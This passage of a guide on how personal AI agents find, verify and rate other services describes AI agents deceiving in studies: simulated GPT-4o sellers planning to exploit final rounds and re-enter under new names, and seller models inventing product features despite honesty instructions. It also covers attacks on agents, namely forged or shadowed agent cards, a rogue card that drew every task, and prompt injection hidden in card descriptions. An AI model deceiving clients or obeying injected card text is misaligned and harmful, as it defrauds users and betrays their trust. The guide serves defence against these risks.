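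The faulty cards had lists where the specification calls for other structures, or weren't at the standard location. This is partly because the standard changed the card's file name in July 2025 and, in version 1.0, replaced the single address with a list, so a card that was correct in spring 2025 no longer is. Publishers get no error message when their cards become outdated. API Evangelist also found that the ten organisations with readable cards scored lower on the general quality of their interfaces than 41 with faulty ones, which it attributes to experienced companies having published first. An agent therefore shouldn't judge a company's quality by whether its card is correct.

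Counts have risen steeply since. An undated page in the related APIs.io catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers with cards, 258 of them conformant. *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026), from mid-November 2026, refers to 934 conformant cards. These figures don't give a growth rate, because some of the increase may come from a wider search and one provider can publish several cards, but they suggest that the August count is already out of date. Even 934 cards is a small number for an agent that needs a lease specialist in a particular country.

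Public cards also omit some of the largest deployments. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so users can start messages and calls through them. In these cases personal agents delegate to other companies' software through connections that the phone maker and app developers have arranged in advance, whereas an agent choosing an unknown service from the open web has no such arrangement.

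### What a signed card proves

Because the agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust the service, a false card can do a lot of damage. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, points out that someone who alters or replaces a card can send the agent's requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real service lacks. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes a version that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls "shadowing", in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

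A2A's answer is a digital signature. The publisher holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and makes the matching public key available to everyone. Signing has to start from an exact sequence of characters, but two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. The publisher therefore first converts the card to a canonical form, with fields in a fixed alphabetical order, no unnecessary spaces and one way of writing each number. It leaves out the signature field, since a signature cannot cover itself. It also writes a short header that names the signing method and the key, and may say where to find the public key. The signature is then

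signature = Sign(private key, B(header) + "." + B(canonical card))

where B converts the data into plain letters, digits and a few symbols.

To check the signature, the agent looks up the public key, rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received, and uses the key to test the signature against that form. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the test fails. The canonical form has strict rules for details such as optional fields left at their default values, so a program that gets them wrong can also reject a genuine card.

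A valid signature proves that the card is unaltered and that the holder of a certain key signed it. It proves who the provider is only if the agent already has a record of which key belongs to that provider, although the specification says without this condition that signatures let clients verify that a card comes from "the claimed provider". Suppose an impostor registers a domain one letter away from the lease company's, copies its card, changes the address, and signs it with a new key. The header points to the impostor's public key, so the check succeeds. If the agent had stored the real company's key after an earlier job, or had obtained it from a trusted source, it would detect the mismatch.

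The Agentic AI Foundation says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", while Ghumare, writing on the foundation's own site, says signing protects a card's integrity but "does not fix identity". Ghumare's description fits an agent's first contact with a service better, though the foundation's holds for later contacts, once the agent has a key on file.

Signing is also optional for both sides. An attacker who can change a card can also delete its signature, so the agent needs a rule to refuse an unsigned card from a company that normally signs. The header doesn't have to include a date either, so someone could serve an old card, perhaps one that lists an address the company has given up. The old card would pass the signature check for as long as the agent accepts the key that signed it.

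A signature cannot show that the signer is honest or competent, or that the skills on the card are real. A fraudulent lease-review company can sign a card full of invented skills, and the card will pass every check. In the decision rule, verifying identity lowers p, the chance of hostility, only by ruling out impostors.

### Other ways to establish identity

Several other schemes address the gap between a key and a company, and an agent can combine them.

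| Scheme | What it establishes | Whom the agent has to trust | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | The connection reaches the named domain | The authorities that issue certificates | Which company owns the domain |
| Signed agent card | The card is as the key holder signed it | Whoever supplied the public key | Whether the skills are real |
| Decentralised identifier | The same party controls the identifier as before | The system that stores its keys | Who that party is |
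| Verifiable credential | A known issuer made a statement about the service | The issuer | Anything the issuer did not check |
| Curated registry | The service met the registry's entry rules | The registry's operator | What the service has done since |

A decentralised identifier is a permanent name that leads to a small document with the owner's current public keys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, approved the format in 2022. The name stays the same when the owner replaces a key or moves the service to another host, so an agent can recognise a service it used two years ago. However, anyone can create such an identifier, and a fraudster can create thousands.

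Verifiable credentials, another W3C standard, come closer to what the user wants to know. An issuer signs a statement about the service, the service presents it, and the agent checks the issuer's signature. For example, a bar association could certify that a lease-review company employs licensed lawyers. Of the schemes in the table, only a credential or a registry entry can include an outsider's judgement of the service's competence. The difficulty is finding issuers to trust, because a credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks, and a fraudster can set up an issuer too. The agent therefore needs its own list of issuers it accepts for each kind of work.

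*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon et al., 2025) describes a working system of this kind. Each agent had credentials from third parties and an identifier anchored on a shared ledger, and agents exchanged these at the start of a conversation. The system showed weaknesses when the language model alone controlled the security procedure, so ordinary software should verify credentials and card signatures and give the model only the results.

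A registry can check services for many agents at once. A2A has no standard interface for registries, as the A2A Project's *Agent discovery* acknowledges, so each registry sets its own rules. Some registries check only the format of an agent's card, and *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) reports on cards that failed such a check. Format checks catch careless publishers but not fraudsters, who will fill in every field. A registry protects users better if its operator confirms the legal company behind each entry, reviews complaints and removes offenders. The operator then has considerable power over which services agents find, and may charge for a good position. ERC-8004, a registry standard for the Ethereum blockchain, avoids a single operator and adds client feedback, though that feedback has its own problems.

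Standards bodies are still working on the basics. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), submitted in July, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that may never become a standard. It distinguishes between discovery before a task begins, for example from a stored file, and discovery during the task, when the agent searches for help it did not expect to need. Discovery during the task is harder to make safe because nobody has had a chance to examine the candidates. The *ARD Specification*, a separate proposal, defines a common way to search for agents and tools, and includes rules for linking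 each entry to its publisher and verifying that link.

For the house move, older methods can partly make up for this. The agent can get the lease company's domain from the tenants' association that recommended it instead of from a search result, and compare the legal name on the site with the public company register. For the deposit, it can rely partly on the bank, because the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area since October 2025 to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. A mismatch is a good reason to stop and ask the user.

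### Descriptions written to be chosen

When the agent has several genuine cards to choose from, the main evidence on each is the service's description of itself. A2A gives a skill a name, a description, some keywords and optional example requests, but no shared definitions of the words used in them. Two companies can both list "lease review" when one has lawyers check the result and the other sends the text to a cheap model. A language model usually matches the task to a skill, so each service has an incentive to tailor its description to that model. Ghumare tells developers that the example requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

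*Agent In the Middle* (2025) describes how Tom Neaves of the security company Trustwave wrote an agent card that presented a rogue agent as the best choice for any request. The agent that distributed work then sent every task to the rogue agent. The attack needed no stolen key or altered card, so a signature would have confirmed that the card was authentic but not that its claims were true.

Milder exaggeration also works. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih et al., 2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a software tool with a suitably edited description more than ten times as often as an equivalent tool with the original description. The experiment tested tools, but a model reads an agent card in much the same way. The result also suggests that an honest company with a plain description will lose work to a competitor that has tested which phrases models prefer.

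Card poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which a service's card contains instructions to the agent choosing among services. Palo Alto Networks calls it "context poisoning" when the instructions are in the descriptions or example requests. Keysight, a test equipment maker, has tested such an attack on agents that use A2A. Card poisoning is more dangerous than a bad choice of service because the agent reads the card while it has access to the user's data. A service can therefore do harm even if the agent never selects it, so an agent that reads fifty cards to find one lease reviewer is exposed to all fifty services.

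### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

The most detailed evidence on how agents choose comes from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues presented in November 2025. Some AI agents in the market buy for customers, and others sell for businesses. The main experiments used 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, with tasks such as ordering a meal or hiring someone for home improvements. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Because the researchers had set each customer's needs and each business's prices, they could compare what the agent bought with the best possible purchase.

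The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search returned exactly the right businesses. They did considerably worse when they had to find suitable businesses themselves. Longer lists of search results did not reliably help, and agents tended to contact only a few of the businesses on them.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Suppose three removal firms make offers and the agent is ten times as likely to accept the first as either of the others. The fastest firm then wins 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time. If the ratio is 30, it wins 94% of the time. Firms would learn to invest in quick replies instead of lower prices, and users would pay more as a result.

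In another set of experiments, some businesses tried to manipulate the buyers by inventing awards, claiming many satisfied customers, spreading fear about competitors or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to strong prompt injection. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that falsely claimed authority or popularity, even without prompt injection.

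These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current agent may well do better. The simulation also left out protections that real buyers have, such as refunds, and its businesses had no reputation to lose. But real companies have far more money and time to find out which manipulation tactics work on a particular model. The large differences between models matter most for users who run a small local model for privacy, since small models did worst against manipulation.

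### Choosing without trusting the card

The agent's developer can reduce these risks by limiting how much of each card the choosing model sees. Software first discards every service that fails a fixed requirement, using fields such as the provider's domain, the accepted file types and the login method. For the lease review, it might keep only services with a verified company and support for PDF files in the user's language. The model never reads the discarded cards, so any instructions in them have no effect. Services fill in these fields themselves, so a fraudster can still enter "lease" as a keyword. But a field limited to a fixed list of values can't contain a hidden instruction and leaves little room for persuasion.

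Some free text will remain because keywords can't describe every service, and the agent should treat it as untrusted data. A separate model without access to the user's mailbox or money can extract a few facts into a fixed form, such as the country covered and whether a lawyer checks the result. The model choosing the service then compares these short entries instead of the advertising. An injected instruction could still corrupt an entry, but it could not directly make the agent send an email or a payment. Adding facts that the service did not write, like the candidate profiles in *DecisionBench*, also helps.

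To counter first-offer bias, the agent should set a deadline, collect all the offers that arrive in time and only then compare them. Putting them in random order removes the reward for speed, since each of three firms has an equal chance of appearing first. But if the model still picks the first offer almost regardless of its contents, the user gets the best of the three only about a third of the time. Ordinary software should therefore calculate the total price of each offer. For the parts that need judgement, the model can compare the same offers several times in different orders. If its choice changes with the order, it has no real preference, and the agent can take the cheapest acceptable offer or show the user the alternatives.

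An allow-list gives the strongest protection against a misleading card, because the agent considers only services that someone has already approved. Each entry should record the service's domain, its public key and the tasks it is approved for, so that a company approved for price comparisons can't start receiving leases. But the agent can't use a good new service until somebody reviews it. Whoever keeps the list can also favour business partners, a risk that applies to the app stores of Amazon and OpenAI as much as to a small registry.

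The agent can be stricter when the stakes are higher. It can search openly for a service to compare removal firms, because that task exposes little. For the lease, choosing from a short list supplied by the tenants' association is safer than relying on a card found on the web, however well written. If none of the listed companies is available, the agent can review the lease itself.

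## Judging a service by its record

Suppose the tenants' association recommends three lease-review companies, and the agent has confirmed who runs each of them but still has to find out which one does good work. Reputation helps in two ways. A company that served past clients well will probably serve the next one well. Reputation also gives the company a reason to behave, because cheating one client can drive others away. The agent should consider these separately, because an accurate record means little if the company plans to close next month, and a company that values its reputation can still do poor work without realising it.

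### What a good record proves

In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail proposed a simple way to turn a record into an estimate. If a service has r good outcomes and s bad ones, the estimated chance that the next outcome will be good is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula in effect starts every service with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a newcomer an estimated success rate of 50%, a service with two good outcomes 75%, and a service with 100 good outcomes 99.0%. A plain percentage would give 100% after a single success. The formula assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An agent that knows most lease-review companies are competent can start them with more imaginary successes.

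Even a long clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. A service that cheats at random on 1% of its tasks has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of a clean record after 100 tasks, assuming clients notice every cheat. If they notice only one in ten, the chance rises to 90%. Clients may notice almost no data leaks, so a company could sell the data from every lease it received and keep a clean record.

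After a hundred tasks without a failure, a service's estimated success rate is 99.0%, just above the 98.6% trust threshold in the earlier example with a 2,000 euro loss. By the 3/n rule, however, its true success rate could still be as low as 97%.

### Why a service might behave

Suppose a service earns a profit of m per period as long as clients trust it. It values a euro in the next period at d euros today, where the discount factor d is below 1. If it cheats now and clients find out, it loses the profit from every later period, which is worth

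dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm / (1 − d)

Honesty therefore pays only if the gain from cheating once is no more than dm/(1 − d). With a profit of 2 euros per period and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 1.90/0.05 = 38 euros. This service's concern for its reputation can protect a small fee, but not a 900 euro deposit. To protect the deposit, the service's profit would have to be about 47 euros per period.

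The 38 euros is also an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that clients always find out and never come back. If they find out half the time, the limit falls to 19 euros. If the service can return under a new name and earn its old profit after missing five periods, the limit is about 8.60 euros.

A large company has more to lose. At the same discount factor, a booking service that earns 2 euros on each of 1,000 bookings a month would give up future profits worth 38,000 euros if it stole a deposit, so stealing just one would be foolish. But if it holds 1,000 deposits of 900 euros at once, it could disappear with 900,000 euros.

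*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this conflict with a mathematical model. In this model, a service with a higher average score or a longer record attracts more business, which increases both the future income it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal today. The paper proves that under some conditions the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. An agent therefore shouldn't entrust more to a service just because its score has risen.

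Some AI sellers plan this kind of exit without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-4o agents on both sides of a simulated market. Only the sellers knew the quality of their goods, and buyers had to rely on advertisements and ratings. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality sale but $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers planned to take advantage of the market's final rounds, and they planned to return under a new name in 63% of cases. GPT-4o is an old model and each condition had only five runs, so the percentages are rough. Human sellers do something similar. The paper cites Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

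### New names and false reviewers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when anyone can start again under a new name. Nobody can tell whether a newcomer is an honest beginner or a cheat who has dropped a bad record, so established members treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have behaved well for a while. Friedman and Resnick prove that as long as names are free, no other arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation. As alternatives to free names, they consider an entry fee and an identifier that a trusted body issues only once to each person. An A2A service needs little more than a web domain, which costs a few euros, so a personal agent has good reason to be wary of services without a history.

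Douceur named the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper and asked whether computers on a network could detect false identities without outside help. They could, for example, send every identity a hard puzzle at the same moment, since one ordinary computer can't solve a hundred puzzles at once, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power could still pass. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Since then, cloud computing has made it easy to rent a hundred computers for an hour.

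Another approach is to accept that false reviewers exist and give them little weight. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the *EigenTrust* algorithm (2003) for file-sharing networks in which some members distributed fake files. Each member i counts its good downloads from member j minus the bad ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total for all members. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. The overall scores t then satisfy

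tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a pⱼ

where the sum covers all members, p is a fixed distribution of trust over a few members chosen in advance, and a is the weight given to it. A rating counts for more if the rater has a high score. A thousand false identities that praise one another gain nothing unless someone with a positive score trusts at least one of them. A patient fraudster can get around this by serving trusted members well and then using the score it has earned to recommend its other identities.

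*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no useful scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants alike. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of false identities. One of these then has the same position in the copy as the most trusted participant has in the original, and a rule that considers only the pattern of ratings must give both the same score. The proof doesn't apply to rules that measure trust from one participant's point of view. EigenTrust also partly avoids the problem, because somebody chooses its initial trusted members.

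*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea of a personal point of view to payments between AI agents. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the payee. A pending payment reserves the trust it uses, and a bad review uses it up permanently. If honest participants have extended a fraudster 10 euros of trust along each of two links, they can lose at most 20 euros in total, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 identities behind those links. In tests with Ethereum transaction data and artificial attacks, losses stayed within this limit.

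*AgentValve* needs a set of honest participants to start the network, so it still depends on somebody choosing whom to trust. A user whose agent has just joined may have no connection strong enough for a 900 euro deposit. The system limits the total that honest participants can lose, but any one of them can still lose money.

### Easy jobs and missing complaints

A fraudster can earn a good record by doing honest work on jobs too small to be worth cheating on. A booking service might handle a hundred 5 euro reservations perfectly and then keep a 900 euro deposit. The beta formula counts every job equally, so the service's estimate would be 99.0% on the day of the theft. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, sellers intended to exploit such differences in value at a rate of 23%. Weighting each outcome by the money at stake makes this kind of fraud much more expensive.

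Honest clients distort records too, mostly by not leaving reviews. Suppose a service does 100 jobs and ten go badly. If half of the satisfied clients leave a review but only one in ten of the dissatisfied clients does, the record shows 45 good outcomes and one bad one. The formula then gives a success rate of 95.8%, although the true rate is 90%.

Fear of retaliation is one reason people don't leave negative ratings. Resnick and Zeckhauser found in a 2002 study of eBay that ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely related, which suggested that people answered good ratings with good ones and bad with bad. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers in 2008. Markets for AI services may face the same problem if services rate their clients. One solution is to publish both ratings at the same time, so that neither side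 can base its rating on the other's.

Personal agents could also fill gaps in a service's record by filing a report after every job, but those reports would still leave out any problems the agents failed to notice. A good reputation may cause more problems to be missed, because clients look less closely at the work of a service they trust.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for a marketplace that receives complaints but can't check who is right. Their simulated sellers were language models that wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, these models invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The marketplace lowers a seller's reputation by

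c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, spares honest sellers who get a few mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest reputation for the same excess of complaints, to make up for the complaints that trusting customers don't make.

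In the simulation, this penalty served consumers and honest sellers better overall than the other penalties Yang and colleagues compared. But they assumed how quickly scrutiny declines as a seller's reputation improves, rather than measuring it in a real market. The allowance also lets a service cheat if it does so only rarely.

### ERC-8004, a public test

ERC-8004 is the main test at scale of a public reputation system for AI agents. It began operating on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later. It has three registries:

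- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its description and addresses, such as the location of its A2A card.
- The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings, with labels for what each rating measures.
- The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task.

An early draft of the standard on Ethereum's site used scores from 0 to 100 and required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. In the deployed version, almost any number is a valid rating, and any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. The owner can easily get around this by opening another account.

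For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The Validation Registry wasn't yet operating on any of them. Few of the 173,473 registered agents appeared to be working services. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

Researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged groups of reviewers that shared a first funder, then recalculated the ratings without those reviewers.

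| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any valid feedback left | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Typical cost of raising a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, only about 6,000 of 34,461 rated agents (17.5%) kept any feedback. A common funder doesn't prove fraud, because a company that pays the first fees for its honest users would leave the same trail. Some groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards. On BSC, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents.

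Ratings flagged as false didn't always raise scores. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ones added 11 points to the typical score. On BSC, they lowered it by about 9 points. Xiong and colleagues think much of the activity is automated rating of many agents at once. On Ethereum, however, flagged ratings affected 81% of rated agents with a working file and a listed service, a far higher share than in any other group there. Clients are most likely to choose these agents.

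The ratings were also hard to interpret. Some reviewers used the "review" label for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Other labels held response times or revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a simple average, so one extreme number can outweigh a long record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

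Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent that attack, but not ordinary false praise. An agent with n ratings and an average of m needs

n(90 − m) / (100 − 90)

perfect ratings to reach an average of 90, rounded up. With four ratings and an average of 80, it needs four. Most agents had so few ratings that one was usually enough. On Base, this cost about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in payments, or 259 times as much.

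### Proposed repairs and the case for the standard

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to both registries. The Identity Registry should have a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that clients can ignore placeholders. The Reputation Registry should give each label a fixed unit and range, and use a median or trimmed average instead of a simple average. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. The registry should also limit the influence of each reviewer and each group of reviewers with a common funder, and influence should cost more when more money depends on the score.

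These repairs would work best together. A median resists one absurd rating, but an attacker who writes more than half of an agent's ratings controls the median. Flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of all ratings on BSC and Base. Limits on groups of accounts that share a funder would help until attackers learned to fund each account from a different source. Nobody has yet tested the combination against attackers who adapt to it.

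The draft standard warns that the simple average is open to Sybil attacks unless the client chooses whose ratings to include. Its stated contribution is to make ratings public in a common format so that others can build better scoring systems. It also recommends matching the evidence to the risk, with client ratings for tasks like ordering a pizza and stronger checks for tasks like a medical diagnosis.

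*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study by OB-David of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that about 95% of registered agents had no clients who had left feedback. Readers replied that most cooperation between agents happens outside the blockchain, so a nearly empty record doesn't prove that trust is absent. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably discourage people from recording it. Another suggestion was that small groups with verifiable records, such as a business consortium, could produce useful evidence without everyone taking part.

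Interest in the standard has grown. Jin and Chen (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, analysed 386,665 identities, and Zhang and colleagues put the number at more than 550,000 by October. But many early registrations were empty, so these totals are a poor measure of how many services are in use.

Until reliable scoring services exist, a personal agent should ignore the average rating and count only ratings from reviewers it has an independent reason to trust. The design's defenders have a reasonable point, since a public list of ratings is useful to anyone who knows which reviewers to believe. But an agent looking for a lease-review company doesn't know which to believe, and trust that exists only outside the blockchain doesn't help it.

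### Better kinds of evidence

Several remedies make a record harder to fake or more relevant to the task.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback tied to proven payment | Each false review costs something | A fraudster can pay itself |
| Forfeitable deposit | A cheat loses money as well as its name | Someone has to prove the cheating |
| Task-specific record | Easy jobs don't count towards hard ones | Each record is shorter |
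| The agent's own log | Nobody else can add false reviews | One user has little experience |
| Log pooled among users | Much more evidence | Users have to trust whoever runs it |

Proof of payment only works if someone checks it. ERC-8004 lets reviewers mention a payment in an accompanying file but doesn't verify it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Even a real payment proves little if the service owns the paying account, because the service gets the money back, minus any marketplace fee. If the marketplace keeps 5%, 100 false jobs at 20 euros each cost a fraudster 100 euros, far less than the 900 euro deposit they might plan to steal. The agent can make the attack more expensive by giving more weight to payments from many independent clients, especially clients with a long history of their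 own.

A forfeitable deposit is money that a service puts up in advance and loses if it cheats. It helps most where reputation is weak, as with a new company or a large payment. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the service has to deposit a fixed share of the money that clients entrust to it. Suppose the service charges a 2% fee, locking up the deposit costs it 1% of the deposit, and it could steal all the entrusted money and start again for free. The deposit then has to be about 99% of the entrusted money, or 891 euros for the house move, to cancel the immediate profit from theft. This calculation leaves out what the service saves by not doing the work, and it assumes that the service loses its deposit after every theft. If clients can prove only half of the thefts, the deposit has to be about twice as large.

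The simulated market shows that deposits can work even when sellers are willing to deceive. Lei and colleagues let sellers back a listing with a deposit, set at $8 for goods advertised as high quality. A misled buyer could pay $1 to challenge the seller and receive the deposit. Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, while profits and buyers' benefits rose. At the experiment's prices, false advertising became less profitable than honesty once buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of the false listings. But when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, counterfeit sales were 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much after five runs.

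In that market, the software had access to the true quality of every product, so each justified challenge succeeded. Proving that a lease review missed a clause through carelessness is much harder, and proving that a company leaked a document is harder still. A deposit offers little protection against harm that nobody can trace. Large deposits also favour rich companies and raise costs for honest ones, which may pass those costs on to clients or spend less on quality.

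Task-specific records address the problem of services building a reputation on easy jobs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, showing how often the service succeeded, how recently, and how strictly its results were checked. In the paper's example, one service has completed 500 software debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. A competitor has completed only 50, with 88% success, but has also completed 30 security audits with 85% success, according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would favour the first service for a security audit. With separate cards, the competitor gets the job because debugging doesn't count and expert checks count for more than automated ones.

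*AgentReputation* proposes a design without testing it in an experiment, and it doesn't settle how to measure how strict a check is. Separate cards also leave less evidence on each one. If a service has 100 clean jobs spread evenly over ten kinds of work, each card has only ten, and its beta estimate is 91.7%, compared with 99.0% for the combined record. For a lease review, an agent could compromise by counting other contract reviews at half weight and ignoring price comparisons.

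The agent's own log is the most reliable evidence, since no outsider can write in it. For each job, the agent can note the service, the kind of task, the amount at stake, the result and how it checked the result. The log works well for services the user needs every week. It will rarely help with removal firms, because most people move house only once every few years.

Pooling logs among users solves that problem. The company behind a personal agent already handles many users' tasks and could count how each service performed. It needs to share only totals for each service and task, not the leases. Users of the same product are harder to fake than blockchain accounts, particularly if the product charges a fee, but a fraudster can still open some accounts. The company also has to resist giving better scores to merchants that pay it a commission.

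An agent can combine its own experience of a service with other users' reports by giving the reports less weight. Suppose it has had three good outcomes and no bad ones, while other users report 200 good outcomes and ten bad ones. If it counts each report as one-fifth of an outcome, the combined record is 43 good outcomes and two bad ones. Adding one to each count to allow for limited evidence gives an estimated 93.6% chance of a good outcome (44/47).

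Agents from different companies could also exchange logs directly. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Exchange Protocol, in which each agent keeps a signed record of its dealings and passes new entries to its peers. If an agent signs two conflicting versions of the same entry, others can prove it and block that agent. However, as with agent cards, a signed entry can still be false. In the paper's experiments, task scores fell by only 3.5% when 40% of the agents were malicious, although the protocol's other safeguards contributed to this result.

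When choosing a service to review the lease for the house move, the agent could start with the pooled record for lease reviews and add any experience of its own. No realistic number of good ratings makes up for the lack of a limit on the removal firm's deposit. A new firm with a 900 euro bank guarantee may be a safer choice than one with 500 perfect ratings and nothing at stake.

### A new service behind an old score

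All of these records describe past work, so a service can change its model and keep its score. Suppose it has 500 good outcomes and no bad ones when it switches to a cheaper model that fails half the time. After 20 more jobs, ten of them failures, its beta estimate is still 97.9%.

The agent can react faster if it gives old results less weight. If each result loses 10% of its weight with every new job, the estimate in this example falls to about 55% after the same 20 jobs. But the record then never contains more than about ten jobs' worth of evidence, so even a perfect service can't score above 91.7%. The agent can keep both estimates and investigate when the recent one drops well below the long-term one.

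The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also change, because the identity is a token that the owner can sell. The buyer gets the ratings with it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers the first 10,000 registrations, notes that the details of an agent's services are in files outside the blockchain. The owner can replace these files without changing the identity. A service with no blockchain identity can change in much the same way when the company behind it sells its web domain or changes its model supplier.

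The agent should store each result with the date, the service's public key, its owner and any model version it advertises. If the key, owner or version changes, the agent can treat the service partly as a newcomer and entrust it with less. An unannounced change of model doesn't alter any of these records, so the agent can discover it only by testing the service itself.

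## Testing what runs behind the service

A tester can detect an unannounced change of model only by sending the service questions and studying the answers. This works best with companies that sell access to a named model, such as GPT-5, because the tester knows what the answers should resemble. A lease-review company adds its own instructions and software to the model, which makes the comparison harder. Its supplier may also substitute a different model without the company knowing.

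### Resellers whose models don't match

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of leading AI models. They attract customers who find the official prices too high or live in countries that the official providers don't serve. The researchers searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 of these services, which had been used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who gave no clear information about their identity.

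The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses where a program can call a model). They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and measures how much the answers differ from those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. On test endpoints the researchers built themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions.

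Zhang and colleagues report evidence that an endpoint has substituted another model only when its answers match those of a specific other model. Different behaviour alone isn't enough, because an unstable connection or changed settings may also cause it. They add that even a match doesn't prove which model ran or that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

Their own results justify this caution. In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, an unlikely substitute for a reseller trying to save money. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest, which a model that small could hardly do. The fingerprint may have been matched to the wrong model, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.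 Other cases are more convincing. Two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled the version of DeepSeek that doesn't reason before it answers, and at one of them its score on the same contest fell by 39 points.

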